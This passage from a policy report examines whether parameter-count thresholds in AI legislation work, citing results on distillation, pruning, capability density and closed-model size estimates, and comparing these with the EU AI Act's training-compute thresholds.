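| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
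| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | unpublished | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has less than a twentieth of R1's parameters and gets about nine-tenths of its AIME score. This comparison somewhat overstates what distillation achieves, because R1 is a sparse model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, about as many as the student. The 14-billion-parameter student is a better example, since it is much smaller than R1 in both total parameters and parameters used per token, and it scores only three points below the larger student on AIME.

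Among the Qwen students, those with more parameters always did better. This pattern did not hold across model families, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse in mathematics than a Qwen student less than half its size.

Other developers soon improved the students without changing their parameter counts, by adding the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had left out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects results in which the 1.5-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, and the 7-billion student's from 55.5% to 69.8%, level with DeepSeek's 14-billion student. A version of the 32-billion student reached 79.7%, practically the same as R1.

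### Learning from a teacher or by trial and error

To test whether small models could learn this without R1, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the distilled version. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter sparse one brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

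The distilled model benefits from everything DeepSeek spent on R1, so the two models in the comparison did not cost the same. But a developer who downloads R1 to use as a teacher doesn't pay for its training, so the comparison is realistic for them.

Alibaba's experience with Qwen3 was similar. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the company put its flagship models through four stages of training after pre-training, but distilled the smaller ones, which took about a tenth of the processor time. To check the method, it took an 8-billion model that had already trained on a teacher's text and continued in two ways:

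| Further training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Alibaba also argues that distillation gave the model new abilities, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after distillation. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is one problem. The evidence that distillation saves processor time is much stronger.

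The smaller Qwen3 models show how quickly the size needed for a given score can fall. Qwen3-4B scored 73.8% on AIME 2024, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which DeepSeek had released only months earlier. Alibaba had also improved the pre-training, so distillation explains only part of the gain.

### When a teacher helps, and how much

Finished products differ in too many ways to show when distillation works. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a controlled study with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their final loss followed a formula of this shape:

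L_student = L_teacher + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and how it compares with the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. The teacher's size isn't in the formula because it affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training was fairly short and the teacher already existed or was useful for something else. The limit on training length rises with the student's size, and with enough text, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who trains a teacher just to make one student would get a better model by spending all the compute on the student directly.

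This last result supports a low parameter threshold because, according to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation doesn't lower the minimum size a model needs to reach a given loss. It only lets the model reach that loss with less training. However, the study measured loss on web text, and R1's students gained their mathematical ability through fine-tuning on worked solutions, which the study didn't test.

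A small student also can't make full use of a very good teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse, because better teachers were harder to imitate. This effect is known as the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it depends on the student's training budget as well as its size, so there is no fixed teacher-to-student ratio for a regulator to use.

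Lu and Liu tested the effect with 24 teachers and a student model with 1.7 billion parameters. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's benchmark results by 4.3% on average, the one with 3.8 billion by 3.5%, and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. These gains are relative to scores of around 40%, so the best and worst of the three differ by less than a percentage point. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, weaker than the student in every respect, raised results by 1.3%.

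The training method can also shrink the gap. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with standard on-policy distillation did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When *SOD* gave less weight to the steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the student did better with the larger teacher than with the smaller one.

### Pruning and repair

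Pruning lowers a trained model's parameter count by deleting parts of the model. A developer can remove whole layers (depth pruning) or make every layer narrower (width pruning). If a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs loses a quarter of each, it keeps 3,072 × 3,072 weights, or 56% of the original number.

Distillation then repairs the damaged model well because the original model can serve as the teacher. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies Nvidia's Minitron method to a Polish model, describes the procedure. The pruned model starts with the surviving weights and learns to match the original's next-word probabilities, ignoring which word actually came next. This takes less than 3% of the original training data.

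Nvidia first used the method to cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that the 8-billion version needed a fortieth of the tokens that Nvidia had used to train its previous 8-billion model. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), the company cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters in two ways, by narrowing its layers and by removing some of them, and the narrower model did better. A company that uses this method trains only the largest model in a family from scratch.

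Pruning lets a developer get under a parameter threshold with little extra compute. A developer with a 15-billion-parameter model and a limit of 10 billion already has the teacher and the starting weights, and needs only a short retraining run. The pruned model will normally be weaker than the original. Nvidia mainly claims that its pruned models beat others of the same size, which is easier than matching the models they came from.

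### How broad the gains are

R1's smallest student is a good example of narrow gains. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares it with Qwen3-0.6B, which is also a product of distillation and has less than half as many parameters:

| Test | R1 student, 1.5 billion | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 45.4 | 55.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 39.9 | 59.2 |
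| BFCL (using software tools) | 14.0 | 46.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 4.9 | 30.3 |

DeepSeek's larger students did much worse when Alibaba tested them on AIME 2024 problems in other languages. The 32-billion-parameter student fell from 72.6% to 44.6%, and the 70-billion one from 70.0% to 29.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell much less, from 73.8% to 60.7%. Alibaba was testing a rival's models against its own, but the contrast suggests that the weakness comes from what DeepSeek taught its students or from the base models it chose, rather than from distillation itself.

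For factual knowledge there is a cleaner test. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, took OLMo-2 1B, an open model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 60 billion more. One copy learned from the text in the ordinary way, and others also learned from the probabilities of a 7-billion teacher. The researchers then measured average scores on six reasoning tests and on three sets of factual questions that the model had to answer without a list of choices:

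| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after post-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Standard distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Selective distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Standard distillation raised reasoning scores by ten points and lowered recall scores by just over one, probably because the teacher's predictions are confident for the next step of a calculation but often uncertain for an obscure fact. Ordinary text states the fact outright, while a student trained to imitate the teacher also learns to reproduce its uncertainty. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, distillation roughly halved the training signal towards the right answer. Those were also the facts the student still had to learn. By the end of pre-training, it had learned 67% of the facts in the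 fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% of those in the fifth where it was least certain.

He and colleagues therefore used the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it was most confident, and trained normally on the rest. This selective distillation improved reasoning far more, and after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) the model no longer trailed in recall. All these models have about a billion parameters, the figure most of the legal texts use, yet their reasoning scores before post-training range from 26 to 45.

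Lu and Liu found that distillation during pre-training produced broad gains. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, their student's perplexity improved by 4.2% on text like its training data and by 8.9% on 11 other collections, including code and legal and medical texts. Distillation from scratch may help a model generalize, while fine-tuning on one kind of worked solution can leave its abilities uneven.

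Distillation does not improve every student model. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on text from a 14-billion-parameter one went from 68.4% to 67.8% on a mathematics test, since it was already good at such problems. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters had little or negative effect on four of 15 reasoning tasks. A student may also surpass its teacher on one test while trailing on others. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its 7-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics but struggled on a broad test of knowledge.

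### Distillation without permission

Because distillation needs only the text a model produces, a company can distil a closed model against its owner's wishes. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing so on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations as groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies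 also use.

It is unclear how much of the companies' progress distillation explains. The advisory says distillation led to much shorter development times and lower costs, and it calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Neither claim measures how much better the models became. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so that entry can only concern later versions.

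Distillation can improve large models as well as small ones, and the parameter count doesn't reflect the improvement in either case. The advisory alleges that Moonshot AI used output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Hiding the reasoning may work better. *DistillGuard* reports that when the teacher's text was cut to answers only, the student's mathematics score fell from 68.4% to 31.4%, well below its score before distillation. But the advisory lists ways of extracting hidden reasoning among the tactics of the companies doing the distilling.

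### Below a line that the teacher exceeds

A law with a threshold of 80 billion parameters would cover R1 and none of its six students. A legislature concerned about R1's mathematical ability would miss the 32-billion-parameter student, which scores the same as R1 on AIME 2024 after some further training by another developer. Lowering the threshold to 20 billion would cover that model but still miss the 14-billion-parameter student, which is nearly as good as the 32-billion one was before the further training.

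A threshold of one billion parameters would cover all six models. It would miss Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 77.6% in Alibaba's tests on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. DeepSeek measured GPT-4o at 74.6% on the same set. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-0.6B scored 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. At this size, distillation can transfer a skill but apparently not broad scientific knowledge. A one-billion threshold is therefore much less likely to miss a generally capable model than one in the tens of billions.

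Still, a parameter threshold cannot account for the teacher, wherever it is set. It treats a model distilled from R1 the same as a model of equal size trained on web pages. A law can account for the teacher only if its criteria include how a model was made, as in the distillation clause of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, or if it counts the teacher's compute as well as the student's.

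## Released models compared with the legal lines

Experiments can show that a small model may match a large one, but seeing how a legal line would sort models in practice requires looking at the ones companies release. Three lines from the bills and proposals can be tested this way: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion (the strict reading of the executive order's "tens of billions") and 80 billion (the figure Bleys attributed to the Center for AI Policy).

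### Fifteen models and three lines

To count a legal line's errors, this section defines a capable model as one that scores at least 74% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question. GPT-4o scored 74% in May 2024, the best result up to then in a table by the research group Epoch AI. The scores below for models released before 2025 come from that table, and the rest come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models.

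| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | not comparable |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | 175 billion | not comparable |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 176 billion | not comparable |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 48 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 15 billion | 71 |
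| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | early 2026 | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | early 2026 | 2 billion | 2 billion | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | early 2026 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | early 2026 | 9 billion | 9 billion | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | early 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 86.1 |
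| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | early 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 31 billion | 85.2 |

The three oldest models, GPT-2 XL, OPT-175B and BLOOM, predate MMLU-Pro. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) left out open models older than Meta's first Llama of February 2023 because most of them could not achieve meaningful scores even on easier benchmarks such as MMLU. Mistral 7B, which is newer than all three, got only 25% on MMLU-Pro, so it is safe to count the three as weak. That makes eight weak models and seven capable ones.

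| Line | Missed, by total count | Needlessly caught, by total count | Missed, by active count | Needlessly caught, by active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 20 billion | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 billion | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The one-billion line covers all seven capable models, but it covers 14 of the 15 models overall, so it barely separates the capable ones from the rest. The 80-billion line misses five of the seven capable models by total parameter count. By active count, it misses all seven and covers only OPT-175B and BLOOM.

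The 20-billion line does best if it counts total parameters, and a stricter definition of capable improves its result further. If the cutoff is 84%, which OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024, only Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen qualify as capable. The 20-billion line covers all three, along with four weaker models, while the 80-billion line misses the two smaller ones.

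The sample deliberately includes both old, large models and new, small ones, so these counts are not error rates. The scores come from different testers, although the two sources nearly agree on gpt-oss-20b (74 and 74.8). The newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes more inference compute. In Qwen's tests, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 66.5% with this step and 55.3% without it.

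The table also can't show why the small models do so well. BLOOM and Qwen3.5-4B differ in training text and methods as well as size, and nearly four years of progress separate them. Within the Qwen3.5 family, where the models have much more in common, the scores in the table rise with each increase in size, so size clearly matters too.

### Pairs in the wrong order

In 2023, Bleys complained about models above 80 billion parameters that were weaker than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is a plausible example. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI scores Llama 2 70B at 116.8 and Falcon-180B at 114.0 on this index. The gap is small, given that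 the index's uncertainty ranges are typically a few points wide.

In a clearer case from the same year, the 20-billion-parameter line would have covered MPT-30B but missed Llama 2 13B, which is the stronger model on Epoch AI's index (105.4 against 100.0).

Several comparisons from 2026 pair models on opposite sides of the 80-billion-parameter line. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of models, gave Qwen3.5-27B a score of 42 on its Intelligence Index, the same as a sparse Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion total parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page plots models by Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. Gemma 4 31B scores 1451, above the 122-billion Qwen model at 1416 and gpt-oss-120b at 1354. Google has an interest in the Gemma result and picked the chart for its own product page, but Artificial Analysis has no such interest in the Qwen result.

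Which of two models is stronger can also depend on the task. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly newer model, beats the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on every major coding benchmark it ran. The lead is only 77.2% to 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but 48.2% to 30.0% on SkillsBench. The larger model does better on tests that depend more on knowledge. According to Qwen, it scores 70.4% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, compared with 66.0% for the smaller one. A line at 80 billion parameters would cover only the larger model, which is the right one for a regulator concerned about knowledge but the wrong one for a regulator concerned about automated hacking, if coding scores are a fair guide to hacking ability.

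### How quickly a fixed line ages

Xiao and colleagues measured how much capability developers get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as a ratio:

density = effective size / actual size

The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

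Nobody has trained a reference model at every size, so the researchers estimated the effective size in two steps. First, they trained six small models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from model size and amount of training text. Then they used larger, finished models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. Running both steps backwards gives a size for any score, assuming the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

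The first Llama had a density below 0.1, and the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. Among 29 open base models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density so far grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = At + B

The growth rate A was about 0.0073 per day, so density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The researchers call this trend the densing law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

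If the law holds, the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months. For a legislature that chose a threshold of N₀ parameters because models of that size had a worrying ability, the size needed for the same ability t months later is:

N = N₀ × 2^(−t/3.5)

On this trend, an ability that requires 80 billion parameters at the start requires 7.4 billion after one year and 1 billion after 22 months. Executive Order 14110 was in force for just under 15 months. A threshold of 20 billion parameters would have had to fall to about 1.1 billion in that time to keep up.

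MMLU-Pro scores allow a rough check of the law against other models. Qwen2.5 32B, with 33 billion parameters, scored 70% in September 2024. In the summer of 2025, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 74%, about as the law predicts. The law also predicts that 1 billion parameters would be enough for 70% by March 2026, but Qwen3.5-2B scored 66.5% and Qwen3.5-0.8B only 42.3%. The trend held in this range of sizes but seems to have slowed as models approached a billion parameters. The slowdown is consistent with the minimum sizes in the loss formulas and is another reason to prefer a low threshold to a high one.

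A much larger sample gives a similar speed. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, used scores for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, close to the factor of 10.8 implied by a doubling time of 3.5 months.

Both studies may overstate the trend, because some developers train on text that resembles or contains the benchmarks. This contamination raises a model's score more than its usefulness. Xiao and colleagues left out fine-tuned models partly for this reason, but they concede that many developers now include such text in the main training run, which makes those models' densities inaccurate. If contamination has grown over time, the true doubling time is longer than 3.5 months. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. It follows only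 the best model at each date, so a typical model lags behind it.

The densing law does not hold for memorized facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open models on obscure facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. At a fixed size, the law would imply a gain of 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured gain was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a critical replication, repeated the analysis of an earlier version in several ways, and the result held each time. A parameter threshold based on what models have memorized would therefore become outdated slowly. But a small model with a search tool can look up many of the facts it hasn't stored.

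Even if the doubling time is wrong, fixed parameter thresholds have clearly become outdated. Artificial Analysis reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 10 on its index and that Gemma 4 31B, released about a year later, scored 39. Both models are above a threshold of 20 billion parameters and below one of 80 billion, so neither threshold separates them. Some of the gain requires more inference compute. Artificial Analysis found that the four smallest Qwen3.5 models wrote far more tokens during its tests than frontier models did.

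Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models with up to 40 billion parameters match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It adds that the real delay may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for benchmarks. These models fit on a gaming processor costing less than $2,500, and a threshold of 80 billion parameters would miss all of them.

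By November 2026, the top small models were Nanbeige4.3-33B, with 306 points on a newer index, and Qwen3.8 27B, with 303, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 and Gemma 4 31B scored 254. With the 84% cutoff, Gemma 4 31B was one of the three capable models above the 20-billion-parameter line. About half a year later, K2 Horizon 7B had overtaken it on the newer index, despite being well below that line.

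### Sizes that companies do not publish

The 15 models in the table have open weights, so anyone can count their parameters, but the advertised figures may still need checking. Willison (2026) points out that Google labels the two smallest Gemma 4 models by "effective" parameters, as it did with Gemma 3n.

The leading closed models usually have no public parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes that the companies behind them don't disclose the figure. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a newsletter article, lists the model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Epoch AI's comparison includes about two dozen closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but gives a size only for GPT-4. That figure, 1.8 trillion parameters, is an outside estimate, since OpenAI never published one.

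One of the two main ways outsiders can estimate a model's size is to work backwards from its speed and price, since larger models cost more to run. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more, because speed and price also depend on the company's hardware, its use of quantization and the number of requests it processes together.

The other way is to test how many obscure facts a model knows. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so knowing more facts requires more parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* asked 93 open models about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Reading the line in reverse turns a closed model's score into a size:

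| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

A two-point difference in the score changes the size estimate by about a quarter. Estimates are also too low for models that often refuse to answer, which probably explains why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth of that for the older Opus 4.6. The estimates don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

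When the researchers tested the method on open models of known size, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The worst errors were large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal line. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but came out at 18 billion, below both the 20- and the 80-billion lines. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B came out at about 490 billion.

The published ranges also leave out the effect of the researchers' own choices. An earlier version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The two replicators found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code rounded negative scores up to zero, which made small models look better than they were. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li, the study's author, agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size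 of closed models and that he should have given a range. He has since removed ambiguous questions and changed the scoring, which produced the 4.7 trillion estimate in the table.

Even errors of this size hardly matter for the largest models. GPT-5.5 is far above the 80-billion-parameter threshold whether it has 1.5 or 9.7 trillion parameters. But the estimates cannot show which side of the line some smaller closed models fall on, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose range runs from 74 to 753 billion. They would also be of little use for a rule that counts active parameters, because factual recall follows the total count much more closely than the active count. In both cases, a regulator would need the power to demand the figure from the developer.

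### Whether developers have avoided a line

There is no good evidence that any developer has chosen a model's size to stay under a legal line. The reasons developers give concern hardware. Google, for example, says in its *Gemma 4* announcement that it sized the models to run efficiently on devices from Android phones to laptops and workstations.

A model's size alone can't show whether its developer chose it with one of these lines in mind. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has almost exactly the number of parameters in the highest of the three lines, but that line comes from a proposal that an American advocacy group had dropped well before Alibaba released the model.

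The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that parameter thresholds are hard to game, since developers have had little to gain from trying under any law so far. If a future law gave them a reason to stay below 20 billion parameters, evasion might be hard to recognize, because a model built to avoid the law could look just like one built to run on a laptop.

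## What legislators adopted instead

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced models since 2024, and all four base their main threshold on training compute. The three states also consider the developer's revenue. The EU rules still use parameter counts as one piece of evidence and require developers to disclose them.

### The EU's threshold for the most advanced models

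The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also document the model and inform the companies that build products on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware against theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

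Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a model in the stricter tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission explained in 2024 that the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of July 27, 2026, marks no change to the article after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

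A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects companies to estimate the compute before a large training run starts, since they reserve processors long in advance. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the threshold. Developers know their parameter counts much more precisely, even if they disagree about which parameters to include.

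For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider has to add up:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that changes the model's parameters
- the operations used to generate training text that isn't public, including text the developer then discards
- the training of any existing model whose weights the developer builds in

A company's compute total can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the generation of publicly available synthetic text, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. These rules address several of the problems with parameter counts. Every operation counts the same at any precision, so training in 4 bits doesn't lower the total. Additional training by the same company also counts, so the total for Kimi K2.5 would be about twice that for K2.

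Pruning doesn't help a developer evade the threshold either, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the pruned model's total. The guidelines offer the formula C = 6ND only for dense models. The provider of a sparse model has to count the operations the model actually performs. This avoids the 18-fold overestimate that would come from putting DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count into the formula.

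### Exceptions in both directions

A provider whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so an argument that fails one year might succeed later for the same model. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for the argument, because a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce.

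The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the number of parameters as the first criterion, followed by the quality or size of the training data, training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The annex also covers benchmarks and reach, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

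The annex sets no parameter threshold and doesn't rank its criteria by importance. The Commission can therefore treat a large parameter count as a reason to designate a model without exempting models with small counts. This is much safer than setting a minimum size. For example, if a 32-billion-parameter model was distilled from a far larger one, the Commission could set aside its modest parameter count and rely on its benchmark scores.

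One drawback of designation is that the Commission must first find the model and make a case, while a numerical threshold applies automatically. The provider's new duties begin only when it learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### Converting a billion parameters into compute

The lower tier depends on whether a model is general-purpose, and the only number the Act gives for deciding this is the billion parameters in recital 98. In practice, the Commission's 2025 guidelines replaced that number with a compute figure. The Commission now normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding on providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

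The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it is above the threshold and produces text. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

According to the European Commission, 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The formula C = 6ND shows how much data that is:

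D = 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

This is about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, training the same model would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/830 of the threshold.

The calculation can also start from the compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so:

10²³ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰

A compute-optimal model at the 10²³ FLOP threshold has about 29 billion parameters and trains on about 580 billion tokens. A developer could use the same compute to train a one-billion-parameter model for much longer. The Commission's conversion works only for small models with extreme over-training.

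Such models are common, and the Commission based the number on products in wide use. Its annex describes seven language models without naming them, along with an image model of one billion parameters that took about 10²³ FLOP:

| Language model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
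| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| H | 1 billion | not given | – | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The largest language model in the list is the only one below the threshold. Older models show the same mismatch between parameter count and training compute. For example, Llama 2 7B meets recital 98's criterion of a billion parameters, but its training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the compute criterion.

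The Commission's figure for model H, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, looks doubtful. It calculated this from processor hours, assuming that the processors ran at half their full speed. By the 6ND formula, a one-billion-parameter model would need 108 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, three times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Either the processors ran much more slowly than the Commission assumed, or they spent much of their time on other work, such as running a teacher model. If model H trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did, the formula gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Both methods are allowed, so for a small model the choice of method could determine whether it crosses the threshold.

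The threshold also depended on which models the Commission used as examples. The Commission's draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission says it raised the number after removing models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The conversion reflects how long companies trained small models in 2025 and would need revising if companies started training them for much longer or shorter.

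### Modified models and students

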